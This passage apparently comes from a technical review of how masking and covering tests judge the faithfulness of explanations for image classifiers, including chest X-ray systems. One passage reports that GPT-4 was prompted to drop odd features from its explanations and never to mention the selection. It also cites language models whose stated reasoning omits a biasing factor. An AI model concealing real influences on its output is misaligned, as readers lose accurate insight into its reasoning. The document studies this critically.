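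They nevertheless reject tests on unfamiliar inputs, for another reason. People expect an explanation to show what a model learned from its data. On inputs unlike anything in the data, the output depends heavily on things the data did not determine, such as the network's random initial weights and the designer's choice of settings. Scores from such inputs then reflect these factors, and readers mistake the scores for information about what the model learned.

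Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a program that classifies single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, an experimenter replaces it with a special mask symbol and records the change in the output. The symbol never appeared in training, so the program's response to it is arbitrary, and that response affects every importance score. A white rectangle is a less extreme case, because part of the photograph remains and white at least appeared in the training images. An experimenter could check how much chance affects the results by training the same classifier from several random starts and comparing the responses to the same rectangles.

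Their remedy is to include altered inputs in the original training. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random, with the same label. Across six collections of texts, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points but made the models much more robust to missing words. They admit that it isn't guaranteed to remove all influence of chance.

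In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues build this idea into a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires that an explanation's importance scores predict the effects of a given kind of intervention within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires that the model was trained to handle such interventions. They argue that common tests with arbitrary masks fail on validity. Their language model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition for hidden words because it was trained on texts with words masked out.

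By this definition, a white-rectangle test of an ordinary ResNet18 could not establish that an explanation is faithful, no matter how many predictions changed. Agreement would also be hard to establish for the 2024 texts, because citing water doesn't imply any particular drop in probability.

Validity is a sensible requirement for a test but a strange one for an explanation. If a network classified a photograph as "lakeside" because of the water, an explanation that cites the water is correct even if the network was never trained on photographs with missing patches. Without such training, covering the water gives weaker evidence about whether the explanation is correct. The definition also suits models built like Steerling-8B, which the definition's proponents developed, and rules out most classifiers already in use.

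### Comparing fills

An experimenter who can't retrain the classifier can at least repeat the test with a different fill. Dadras and colleagues did this for their composition labels, using a blur as well as the average colour.

| Covered region | Flip rate, average colour | Flip rate, blur | Logit drop, average colour | Logit drop, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' regions | 0.21 | 0.10 | 2.03 | 1.02 |
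| Random masks of equal area | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Full image | 0.76 | 0.26 | 4.08 | 2.31 |

Changing only the fill changed the flip rate for the experts' regions by a factor of two, so flip rates from studies with different fills are not comparable. The relative effects were much more similar. Covering the experts' regions with white caused 50% of the logit drop from covering the whole image, and blurring them caused 44% of the drop from blurring the whole image. With either fill, the experts' regions mattered five to six times as much as random ones. Reporting the drop as a share of the full-image drop would make results from different fills easier to compare.

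The bottom row also suggests why blur has less effect. Blurring the entire photograph flipped only 26% of the labels, probably because a horizon or a centred subject is still visible. Jain and colleagues could likewise roughly recognise the contents of fully blurred ImageNet photographs. Blur reduced the missingness bias of their ResNets but did not remove it. Gentler fills produce less unfamiliar inputs partly because they hide less, so a smaller effect doesn't mean a fill is more accurate.

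Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, compared black masks with realistic replacements in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used photographs that contained a certain object and asked the models whether it was there. They then blackened the object's exact shape, blackened the whole rectangle around it, or had an image generator replace it with an unrelated object. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

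| Model | Original | Black shape | Black rectangle | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

For every model, the rectangle lowered the share more than the exact shape did. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the rectangle also hiding the surroundings and the silhouette. The larger black area could also have contributed.

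Replacing the object had the largest effect, although it added no black patch. If the unfamiliar look of a mask were the main cause of changed answers, black patches should have had a larger effect than replacement. Replacement may have had more effect because a black patch doesn't show that the object is absent. If a glove-shaped patch covers a baseball player's hand, it is reasonable to answer that there is a glove, but a different object in the hand is evidence against one.

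A white rectangle over a lake likewise doesn't rule out a lake behind it, so a classifier might keep predicting "lakeside" from the mountains and the shoreline. Masks can therefore change too few predictions as well as too many. But these models answer questions and draw on knowledge learned from text, so the comparison may not apply to a ResNet18, for which black patches are more disruptive.

Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly each model preferred "yes" to "no". This preference weakened after every alteration, even where the answer stayed the same. This is another reason to record probabilities as well as flips.

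### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided the need for a fill by creating their own images. They rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 imaginary bird species. Every bird has the same body, but each species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove the beak, they rendered the scene again without it, so the background appeared where the beak had been.

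The training set also included birds with missing parts. Such a bird may fit several species, so the training target gives equal probability to every species that has all of the remaining parts. Suppose three species differ only in their tails. When the tail is missing, the probability of the original species should fall from 1 to 1/3. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows how far the probability should fall when the water disappears.

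Two of the tests that Hesse and colleagues built on these images closely resemble the highlighting and covering tests. One removes every part that an explanation treats as unimportant and checks whether the prediction stays the same, and the other removes the parts it treats as important and checks whether the prediction changes. They applied such tests to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. They did not test explanations written as sentences, but the images would suit these well, because a sentence that cites the beak and the tail refers to two definite parts, and no annotator would have to decide where to draw a rectangle.

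The birds are less realistic than ordinary photographs. They differ in only five parts, and a network trained on incomplete birds may work differently from one trained on ordinary photographs. One of the tests compares each part's importance score with the effect of removing that part alone. This assumes that the network processes the parts individually, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge need not be true. An explanation method that does well in these controlled tests could still fail on ordinary photographs.

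### Why the selected neurons changed

Wojciechowski and colleagues found that covering changed an average of 78% of the neurons their system selected, and nine of the ten in a typical image.

This figure could support the explanations. If the rectangles hid what the cited neurons had detected, those neurons would have stopped responding, and the network would have based its new prediction on what was left. But the rectangles' unfamiliar appearance could also have produced the same figure. Neurons that respond to white areas or straight edges would then have become relevant, and the disturbance could have changed the relevance of many others, even if the hidden region had not mattered to the original prediction.

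The flipped predictions complicate both readings, because a flip alone changes which neurons are selected. Suppose the 88% flip rate came from the same images, and none of the selected neurons changed in the 12% that kept their class. The flipped images would then need an average change of 0.78/0.88, or 89%, which is close to the reported median. The published figures are therefore consistent with the neurons changing only because the class did. They are also consistent with other explanations, which separate figures for flipped and unflipped images would narrow down.

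The system's output could help to decide between the readings because it shows where in the image each selected neuron is active. New neurons that are active in the uncovered mountains suggest that the network used the remaining evidence instead. If they are active mainly on the rectangles, they are probably responding to the fill. Covering the same regions with the average colour instead of white would be a further check, because neurons that respond specifically to white should then disappear from the list.

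## Replacing the annotators with a model: chest X-rays

People can draw rectangles on only a limited number of images, and the rates published in 2024 are consistent with as few as 50. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) replaced the annotators with a program in *WeNLEX* and tested about a thousand explanations for each version of their system.

WeNLEX explains the labels that a DenseNet-121, a common type of network, gives to chest X-rays. The network rates each of ten labels "positive", "uncertain" or "negative". Some labels are diagnoses, such as atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and others are signs that support a diagnosis, such as a lung opacity (an area that looks whiter than it should). WeNLEX writes one explanation for each diagnosis the network rates positive or uncertain.

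### How WeNLEX learns to explain

Most earlier systems of this kind learned by imitating doctors' explanations. Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that such a system gives the doctors' reasons, which may not be the network's. They therefore train WeNLEX on the network's own responses.

During training, WeNLEX represents each explanation as a list of 768 numbers. A second network turns the list into a small grey image, which the DenseNet processes like an X-ray. The feature loss averages the DenseNet's internal features over the images generated from all explanations of an X-ray, and requires this average to resemble the features of the real X-ray. The classification loss requires the DenseNet to reach the same diagnosis from the generated images as from the real X-ray. A third loss keeps the explanations plausible by making them resemble a small set written by doctors, usually five per diagnosis.

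The faithfulness objectives apply to the 768 numbers, which a separate decoder turns into words only after training. The numbers could contain information that helps generate the right image but is missing from the sentences, so the sentences need to be tested separately.

### The test with CheXagent

*A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024) describes CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. Rio-Torto and colleagues give CheXagent the X-ray and the explanation, and it returns the coordinates of one or more boxes. They hide the areas inside the boxes and run the DenseNet again. They mention no limit on the hidden area, whereas the human annotators in 2024 could cover at most half of the image.

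They also changed the second measure. Wojciechowski and colleagues averaged the drop in probability. Rio-Torto and colleagues take the absolute difference in the diagnosis's logits, with "uncertain" and "positive" considered together:

difference = |score before covering − score after covering|

This counts rises as well as falls, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. WeNLEX scored about 0.3.

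The paper gives no formula for combining the two logits, and the values may not be logits. Lowering a logit by 0.3 reduces a probability of 0.60 only to about 0.53, yet more than nine in ten decisions flipped. Either most predictions were close to a tie, or the "negative" logit moved much more than the other two, or the values are differences in probability, as their symbol Δp suggests.

It is also unclear whether a flip means a change in the diagnosis that the text explains or a change in any of the ten labels. The second definition would make high rates easy to reach. If each label changed independently in 22% of cases, at least one of the ten would change in 92% of cases.

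### Why the supervised model scored highest

*Parameter-Efficient Generation of Natural Language Explanations for Chest X-ray Classification* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2024) introduced a system that learns from doctors' explanations, and Rio-Torto and colleagues retrained it for comparison. The other five rows in the table are versions of WeNLEX. "Frozen" means the classifier was already trained and did not change. The last column shows how much the explanations of one diagnosis repeat each other, on a scale from 0 to 100.

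| Training of the explanations | Classifier | Flip rate | Difference | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised by doctors' texts | trained jointly | 97.63% | 0.565 | 8.8 |
| Plausibility only, adversarial | frozen | 94.72% | 0.267 | 41.6 |
| Plausibility only, distribution matching | frozen | 91.95% | 0.319 | 10.4 |
| Distribution matching and feature loss | frozen | 92.48% | 0.324 | 2.7 |
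| The same with classification loss | frozen | 91.48% | 0.333 | 4.0 |
| The same with classification loss | trained jointly | 95.65% | 0.320 | 1.9 |

The supervised system ranks first on both measures, although Rio-Torto and colleagues consider systems of this kind plausible but unfaithful. They do not discuss this result.

One possible reason is that the table involves three different classifiers. The two that were trained jointly with their explanation systems have the highest flip rates for texts that aren't highly repetitive, so joint training may make a classifier easier to disturb. The size of the differences also depends on the classifier. If the supervised system's classifier simply produced logits 1.7 times as large, a difference of 0.333 would become 0.566. Training a supervised explainer for the frozen classifier and testing its texts on that classifier could remove this problem.

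The flip rates are also close to their maximum, which leaves little room for a better explanation to score higher. This ceiling shrinks the differences between systems, but it can't by itself rank a less faithful system first, and it doesn't explain the large gap in the second measure.

CheXagent may also be better at locating what doctors' phrases refer to. Its training data included MIMIC-NLE, the collection of doctors' explanations that the supervised system imitates. However, another experiment in *WeNLEX* counts against this as a reason for the flips. Rio-Torto and colleagues trained a version that writes for laypeople, in which "basilar opacity" became "widened areas". It flipped 91.43% of decisions, compared with 91.48% for the medical version, though the mean difference fell from 0.333 to 0.284. They suggest that CheXagent could still use the descriptions of location, which changed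 less than the medical terms.

The supervised explanations might be faithful, since the system receives the classifier's features and predictions. Rio-Torto and colleagues infer from how the system learned that they are not. On another of their measures, whether a text mentions the evidence that the classifier predicted, the supervised system scored 10.4 out of 100, compared with 4.9 to 9.4 for the frozen versions of WeNLEX and 10.6 for the jointly trained one.

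### Comparisons with the same classifier

The four versions with a frozen classifier give a fairer comparison, because they explain the same predictions of the same network. Of these, the adversarial version had the most flips, at 94.72%, but ranked last by absolute difference. Its training included neither of the objectives for faithfulness, and its texts were by far the most repetitive. Rio-Torto and colleagues suspect that it had collapsed to very similar explanations for each diagnosis. Texts that hardly vary between patients can't explain much about how the network classified a particular X-ray.

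Adding the feature loss raised the flip rate from 91.95% to 92.48%, a gain of five or six flips across 1,038 explanations. Rio-Torto and colleagues cite this gain as part of their evidence that the loss improves faithfulness. Adding the classification loss then lowered the rate to 91.48%.

Changes of this size can come from the random start of training. Three further runs with the settings of that last frozen version averaged 92.14%. That differs from the main result by 0.66 percentage points, which is more than the gain from the feature loss. The feature loss also raised the mean difference by 0.004, but repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.03. These results are no good evidence that the loss made the explanations more faithful. Together with the adversarial version's flips, they suggest that the flip rate in this setup is almost unrelated to faithfulness.

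### Radiologists' boxes and boxes elsewhere

Rio-Torto and colleagues report no random boxes or other control masks, so we don't know how often hiding an arbitrary part of the X-ray would flip the DenseNet's decision. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran such a control on other models. They used 452 questions about findings that were present and that radiologists had marked with boxes. They blacked out a marked box, then a box of the same size elsewhere, and counted how many correct answers changed. The second box was either in a far corner or over a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror image of the marked box on the other side.

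| Model | Radiologists' box | Comparable part of the chest | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, a classifier without text input | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |

A corner often contains little of diagnostic interest, so it is an easy control to beat. The mirrored box is stricter because it hides similar tissue. It can be too strict for pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), which usually affects both sides, because the mirrored box may hide real evidence. For edema, covering the mirrored box changed between 33% and 58% of the three vision-language models' correct answers.

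Hiding the regions radiologists had marked changed about 6% of correct answers from the classifier without text input, while hiding the regions CheXagent marked changed more than 91% of the DenseNet's decisions. The studies differ in several ways. For example, Lotfinia and colleagues counted only correct yes-or-no answers and hid one box at a time when a finding had several. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that CheXagent's boxes were very big, that the DenseNet was unstable, or that the criterion for a changed decision was easy to meet.

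Some evidence suggests instability. The frozen classifier had an AUC of 65.13, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks X-rays with a condition above those without it. Only 128 of the 1,038 explanations were for predictions with the correct diagnosis and evidence.

A DenseNet-121 can also rely on parts of an X-ray that no doctor would cite. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained this type of network on another collection and then hid either the lungs or everything else. The network distinguished conditions better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. A radiology resident found just 2 of 35 conditions in images with the relevant region hidden. If the classifier in *WeNLEX* behaves similarly, its explanations would tend not to mention this reliance, because the plausibility objective makes them resemble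 what doctors write.

### The colour of the box

Rio-Torto and colleagues do not say what they filled the boxes with. Besides causing missingness bias, the fill can make a disease appear present or absent. Air looks dark on an X-ray, while fluid and dense tissue look bright. A white box over a lung could resemble an opacity and make the classifier more confident in the diagnosis. This increase would improve the explanation's score on absolute difference, and also on flip rate if a change from "uncertain" to "positive" counts as a flip. A black box could resemble healthy lung, or the trapped air of a pneumothorax.

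*Abnormality Detection and Localization in Chest X-Rays using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that black patches worked better than grey ones for finding the regions behind a prediction, because X-rays are mostly grey and a grey patch hides little. Saying that the pixels were "set to zero" would not specify the patch's colour, because zero is black on a scale from 0 to 1 but mid-grey on a scale from −1 to 1.

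### Errors in CheXagent's boxes

On 149 phrases from radiology reports, Chen and colleagues measured a mean IoU of 0.627 between CheXagent's boxes and the reference boxes. In *PadChest-GR*, where two radiologists boxed each finding, the median IoU between their boxes was 0.530. The images and phrases differ, so the comparison is loose, but CheXagent may be about as good as a second radiologist at this task.

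CheXagent does worse at related tasks. In *RadVLM*, Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues (2025) scored its boxes by mean average precision, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. CheXagent scored 69.7 out of 100 for phrases, 26.0 for named abnormalities and 6.2 for anatomical regions such as "right lung", which its training had not covered. *CheXGround* (2026) also found it weak on anatomical regions, and notes that the models it compared often return no box or one that extends too far.

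Both errors affect the covering test. If there is no box, nothing is hidden, so the decision can't flip, and the case lowers the flip rate unless the experimenter excludes it. Rio-Torto and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these cases. They may have left some out, because none of their main flip rates matches a whole number of flips out of the stated number of explanations. A box that is too large inflates the score.

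CheXagent might also ignore part of the text. Suppose an explanation cites an opacity in the left lung, but the only opacity is in the right one. CheXagent also receives the X-ray, so it may box the real opacity, and the false explanation then gets credit for the flip. When Chen and colleagues asked it to choose between the left and right side for a finding, it was correct 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

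The phrases in CheXagent's grounding tests also described things that were in the image. When WeNLEX explains a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia, there may be no correct box, and those tests don't show what CheXagent does in that case.

### Scale and repeatability

*WeNLEX* tested about two dozen trained systems with roughly a thousand explanations each, and drawing boxes by hand for some 25,000 explanations would be impractical. With a thousand explanations, a flip rate of 92% has a margin of sampling error of only about 1.7 percentage points either way. CheXagent can also return the same boxes for the same input, so other researchers can repeat the test exactly. But they would also repeat its errors, and using more images wouldn't correct a tendency to draw boxes too large.

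Radiologists could check a few hundred of CheXagent's boxes to estimate its error rate. Automation also makes it easy to produce control masks by moving the boxes at random, or by drawing them from another patient's explanation or from the name of the diagnosis alone.

The control with only the diagnosis would be especially informative here. CheXagent's answers from the X-ray alone already matched the frozen classifier's predictions in 82% of cases, so it might box much the same region without reading an explanation.

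## What a flip, or its absence, says about the explanation

In 2024 and again in 2026, researchers took high flip rates as evidence that explanations were faithful. For a single image, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The explanation cites a feature F.
2. The annotator covered F and little else.
3. The prediction changed because F was missing.
4. Therefore the model relied on F.

The explanation of the lakeside photograph plainly cites water, whereas a vaguer phrase such as "items with straight features" would leave it unclear what was cited. If covering the water flips the label, the model may still not have relied on water, because an unstable classifier may flip whatever region is covered, and the white rectangle may itself cause the flip. Even if control masks and other fills rule out both possibilities, the rectangle may have also covered something else that the model relied on. If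 the label does not flip, it is still risky to conclude that the model did not rely on water, since other evidence may have been enough.

### The place and the concept

If covering the lake with a rectangle flips the classification, something in that region mattered, but it may not have been the water. The rectangle also hides most of the blue in the photograph, the reflections of the mountains, the shoreline, and perhaps a boat. A network that detects large blue areas and has no feature for water would flip just as readily as one that detects water.

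The wall clock text that Wojciechowski and colleagues print cites three reasons in one sentence. These are clocks and other gauges, round objects, and black and white objects, all at the bottom-right corner, centre and bottom of the image. The same rectangles hide all three, so if the prediction changes, the change supports each reason equally. It also gives the same support to "numerals", which the text doesn't mention.

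An explanation with the wrong noun gets the same score as one with the right noun if both lead to covering the same rectangles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on language models, where one way to test a sentence about a model's internal state is to try to reconstruct the state from it. A sentence can pass this test and still say something false about the state. The paper recommends intervening on what the sentence claims. Covering intervenes on a region of the picture, so it tests the noun only indirectly.

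Heatmaps have the same limitation. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that heatmaps for different bird species usually highlight the head or upper body and look almost identical.

Networks use cues such as texture and shape separately. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), a ResNet50 kept 80% of its original performance when a filter smoothed away texture and 83% when shuffling large squares of the image destroyed the overall shape. The small difference doesn't show which cue matters more, because such alterations may destroy unequal amounts of useful information, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) warns. A white rectangle removes texture, shape and colour together, so it can't separate their effects.

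Even methods designed to measure the effect of concepts often do it by covering parts of the image. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a vision-language model to find the patches of an image that match a word, then compares the classifier's predictions with those patches visible and hidden. It combines the results over many images and gives a low score to concepts whose effect varies erratically. Using many images reduces the influence of coincidences, such as a boat that happens to be on the lake in one photograph, but it doesn't help with things that always occur together. The paper gives the example of a gender classifier that relies more on smiling than on baldness when it predicts "male", but hiding a smile also hides the lips and part of any beard in every photograph.

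### When covering changes nothing

In *MACE*, Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) describe a tool that breaks a classifier's response to an image into concepts such as ears, legs and background. They applied it to a network that recognises ten kinds of animal. When they masked the region for the "ear" concept in one photograph, the class probabilities hardly changed. They attribute this to the network compensating with the other concepts. To measure faithfulness, they therefore masked all the concepts together and recorded the drop in probability.

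Masking all the regions together avoids the problem of compensation, but it cannot show whether the ear in particular was a reason for the classification. A simpler explanation of the original result is that the network never used the ear.

*Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) describes a thought experiment in which every image consists of two identical halves. One classifier uses only the left half and another only the right, and both are equally accurate. Covering the left half disrupts the first classifier but doesn't affect the second. Each classifier uses only one of the two copies of the evidence, so the image alone doesn't show whether covering a region will disrupt a given classifier.

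In the animal example, one could cover the other concepts first and then the ear. If covering the ear now changes the network's output, the network can use the ear.

A simple model shows how the covering and highlighting tests respond to redundancy. Suppose a network adds up points for the cues it finds and predicts "lakeside" if the total is more than 2. If water and mountains are worth 3 points each, either is enough, which is an "or" rule. If they are worth 1.5 points each, the network needs both, which is an "and" rule. In a third network, water is worth 3 points and mountains are worth none. Assume that covering a cue only removes its points.

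| Rule | Explanation cites | Class when the cited region is covered | Class when only the cited region is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or mountains | water | stays | stays |
| Water or mountains | both | changes | stays |
| Water and mountains | water | changes | changes |
| Water and mountains | both | changes | stays |
| Water only | water | changes | stays |
| Water only | both | changes | stays |

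If an explanation is faithful, the class should change in the covering test and stay the same in the highlighting test. The text that cites only water is true of all three networks, but it fails the covering test under the "or" rule and the highlighting test under the "and" rule. The text that cites both cues passes both tests for all three networks, even the one that ignores mountains. The tests can therefore penalise a text for omitting a decisive cue, but not for adding an unused one. In the 2024 study, only the limit on the covered area discouraged long lists of cues.

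Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation have long discussed the "or" case. Covering a cue applies what they call the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different but for this cue. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use a broader definition that goes back to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In the two-cue example, a set of cues is a cause if removing all of them changes the class and removing only some of them does not. Each cue in the set then has a degree of responsibility:

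responsibility = 1/k

Here k is the size of the smallest such set that contains the cue. Water has a responsibility of 1 under the "and" rule and 1/2 under the "or" rule, because under "or" one must remove the mountains too. If any one of three cues were enough, each would have a responsibility of 1/3. Covering one cue at a time detects only the cues with a responsibility of 1.

Kelly and Chockler prove a related result for classifiers whose predicted class never changes when more of the image is revealed. For such a classifier, every necessary set of pixels overlaps every sufficient set, meaning every set that is enough by itself to produce the class. Covering a region can therefore change the class only if the region overlaps every sufficient set. Real classifiers can violate the assumption, as the ladybug reclassified as a newt showed, so covering one of two sufficient regions may change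 the class even when the other stays visible.

Redundancy is fairly common. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into 49 squares and searched for minimal combinations of squares that gave a VGG network at least 90% of its original confidence. Their widest search found a single such region in 79% of the photographs and two to four non-overlapping regions in another 18%. The paper also reports an average of 1.87 separate regions per photograph, which conflicts with the average of about 1.2 that these percentages imply. The search can miss regions, so even the lower figure may be an underestimate.

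Some of the alternatives would surprise a person. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet50 labels "racket". Two of the regions they found sufficient contain part of the racket and give a confidence of about 0.23. Another contains part of the player's shorts and gives 0.25. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) also found that a network linked "boat" to the water and blue sky as well as several parts of the boat.

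An explanation that cites only the racket could fail the covering test because the shorts remain visible. The explanation would be incomplete, but the failure would not mean that the network ignored the racket.

### What the explanation leaves out

An annotator covers the regions the text cites, so nobody directly tests features the text doesn't mention. This matters for the 2024 system because its prompt instructed GPT-4 to remove some of the features the relevance calculation had selected.

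GPT-4 had to decide which detected objects did not fit the predicted class and omit them. The prompt gives "animal heads" for the class "dentist" as an example. GPT-4 had to keep objects with an indirect link to the class, such as a fountain for the sea, because both contain water. It was also told never to mention that it had made a selection. Readers of the finished text therefore can't tell whether the network relied only on sensible objects or also on strange ones that GPT-4 left out.

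The rule makes the texts more plausible, and it may often remove only MILAN's mistakes. But it can also remove a strange reason that the network really uses. Suppose many of the lakeside photographs in the training data show dogs, and the network has learned to add 1 point to the lakeside score for a dog and 3 for water. If GPT-4 drops the dog from the explanation, the explanation still passes both tests, even though the dog contributed a quarter of the points. Covering the water lowers the score from 4 to 1 and changes the class, while leaving only the water visible gives a score of 3 and keeps the class.

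In another photograph, reeds partly hide the water, which is worth only 1.5 points. The dog brings the total to 2.5, so it decides the prediction. With only the water visible, the total falls below 2 and the highlighting test fails. The test can therefore reveal that an explanation omits a decisive feature, but it doesn't show which one, and it would also fail if the region were incomplete or the fill disruptive.

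Nobody has reported how often the filter removed a real influence. Raters judged that 44% of GPT-4's texts left out something important from the list, but they were not asked whether GPT-4 had dropped it as unsuitable or to save space. One could test this directly by covering the positions of the dropped neurons and seeing whether the prediction changes.

Language models also make omissions of this kind. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' written reasoning systematically omitted a biasing feature that had been shown to drive the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test in which an experimenter adds one factor to the prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the factor. The explanation is faithful if it mentions a factor that changed the decision, or leaves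 out one that didn't. Unlike in the covering test, where the explanation determines what gets tested, the experimenter chooses the factor without consulting the explanation, so the test can detect an influence that the explanation omits.

### Features that depend on the rest of the picture

The second step of the argument assumes that covering the water changes nothing else. The other pixels do stay the same, but a network may compute its features at the mountains partly from the water.

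In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) examined classifiers that explain a prediction by matching parts of the image to stored examples. In most of the networks that earlier studies had used for this, every unit in the matching layer depends on every pixel. In the network whose units depend on the fewest pixels, the average is about 70% of the image. This dependence may be very weak, so distant pixels don't necessarily matter much.

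In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) showed that altering only pixels outside the box that a prototypical-parts classifier presents as its match can weaken that match. In one example, its strength fell by 75%. Their algorithm searched for the most damaging alterations, so a white rectangle would usually weaken the match less.

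Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured the effect of removing whole parts. They studied vision transformers that divide a bird into parts and state how much evidence each part contributed. Let e_n be the evidence that a model credits to part n. Then:

cross-part conflation = Σ |e_n(only part n visible) − e_n(full image)| / Σ |e_n(full image)|

retained evidence = Σ |e_n(part n removed)| / Σ |e_n(full image)|

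Both sums run over all the parts. If the evidence for the head came only from the head, removing the other parts would not change it, and removing the head would eliminate it. In five existing models, conflation ranged from 8% to 52%, and retained evidence from 62% to 108%. Most of the evidence these models credited to the head, for example, could therefore remain after the head was removed.

The fill accounts for only a little of this. Tomczyk and colleagues also built a model that processes each part separately, which makes conflation impossible. Replacing a part with the average colour left this model with 6% of the evidence, and replacing it with a blur left 19%.

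One reason, offered in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), is that a transformer's features at one part of an object apparently contain information about the whole object. The researchers tried to predict local attributes, such as the colour of a beak, from features at different parts of a bird. For one widely used model, features from the correct part were better than features from other parts by only 0.019 in mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage rose to 0.070 when the model processed each part in isolation. For faces, isolation raised it from 0.036 to 0.266.

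There were weaker signs of the same effect in chest X-rays. In 53% of cases, the part of the image whose features gave the strongest signal for a finding overlapped the region radiologists marked. This rose to 62% when the model processed the parts in isolation. Mixing between parts therefore explains only some of the mismatches.

These measurements come from transformers, which mix information across an image more freely than a ResNet18 does, and nobody has repeated them on the 2024 classifier. But the concern still applies to its explanations, because the system locates a neuron by where it is active, and the pixels that activated it may be elsewhere. If an explanation places water in the lower half but some of the evidence came from the mountains, covering the lower half might have little effect, even though the explanation matches the activation map.

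Covering the lake may flip the prediction by weakening a feature that the network computes at the mountains. The flip still shows that the lake's pixels mattered, since the experimenter changed nothing else, but it doesn't show that the network detected water there and used it as separate evidence.

### Three claims that a flip might support

The narrowest claim is that the cited region matters for the prediction on this image. A flip supports this claim if covering other regions of the same size and shape rarely changes the prediction. Redundancy and mixing between parts don't weaken the claim, because it concerns only the effect of covering those pixels.

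The claim that the stated reason is the model's reason is a bigger one, because it requires that the network responded to water rather than to blue or to reflections, and that the text leaves out nothing of similar importance. The covering test provides some support, since a text about water would be wrong if the lake's pixels had no influence. For stronger evidence, an experimenter has to change the water while keeping the region's other properties, as tests of single attributes attempt to do.

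The broadest claim is that a method produces faithful explanations in general. The 2024 results come from one ResNet18 with low accuracy, so they don't show how well the method would work on a network with different neurons or on other kinds of images. An average can also obscure regular failures on a group of images, such as those where GPT-4 left out an odd but real influence.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines a method as faithful only with respect to a named model, kind of intervention and tolerance for error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recommends treating each intervention test as a specific diagnostic, because it may detect only one kind of dependence. It found that highlighted words could score well for faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether a language model had used the context it was given.

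### How strongly a result counts

A result is evidence against an explanation if it occurs more often with unfaithful explanations than with faithful ones. The published rates allow a rough calculation for the ResNet18 if we assume that the 2024 system's texts behave like faithful explanations and that the captions, whose author knew nothing about the classifier, behave like unfaithful ones. Dividing a result's rate for the system's texts by its rate for the captions then gives the factor by which that result should multiply the odds that an explanation is faithful.

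| Result | 2024 system | Captions | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class changes when the region is covered | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.76 |
| Class stays when the region is covered | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Class stays when only the region is visible | 0.34 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Class changes when only the region is visible | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

If the probability that the explanation is faithful starts at 50%, a flip in the covering test raises it to 64% and the absence of a flip lowers it to 19%. For this classifier, then, a failed covering test is stronger evidence than a successful one. A flip in the highlighting test lowers the probability only to 45%. One can't simply multiply the factors by which the two tests change the odds, because their results on the same image are related.

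These numbers are only illustrative, because some of the 2024 system's texts are surely unfaithful and the difference in region size probably accounts for part of the difference in flip rates. But the calculation shows that a flip is more informative when faithful text causes flips much more often than arbitrary text does. If arbitrary text flipped only 5% of a more stable classifier's predictions and faithful text still flipped 88%, a flip would multiply the odds that a text is faithful by almost 18. On the chest X-rays, every kind of explanation flipped more than 90% of decisions, so a flip there hardly changes the odds.

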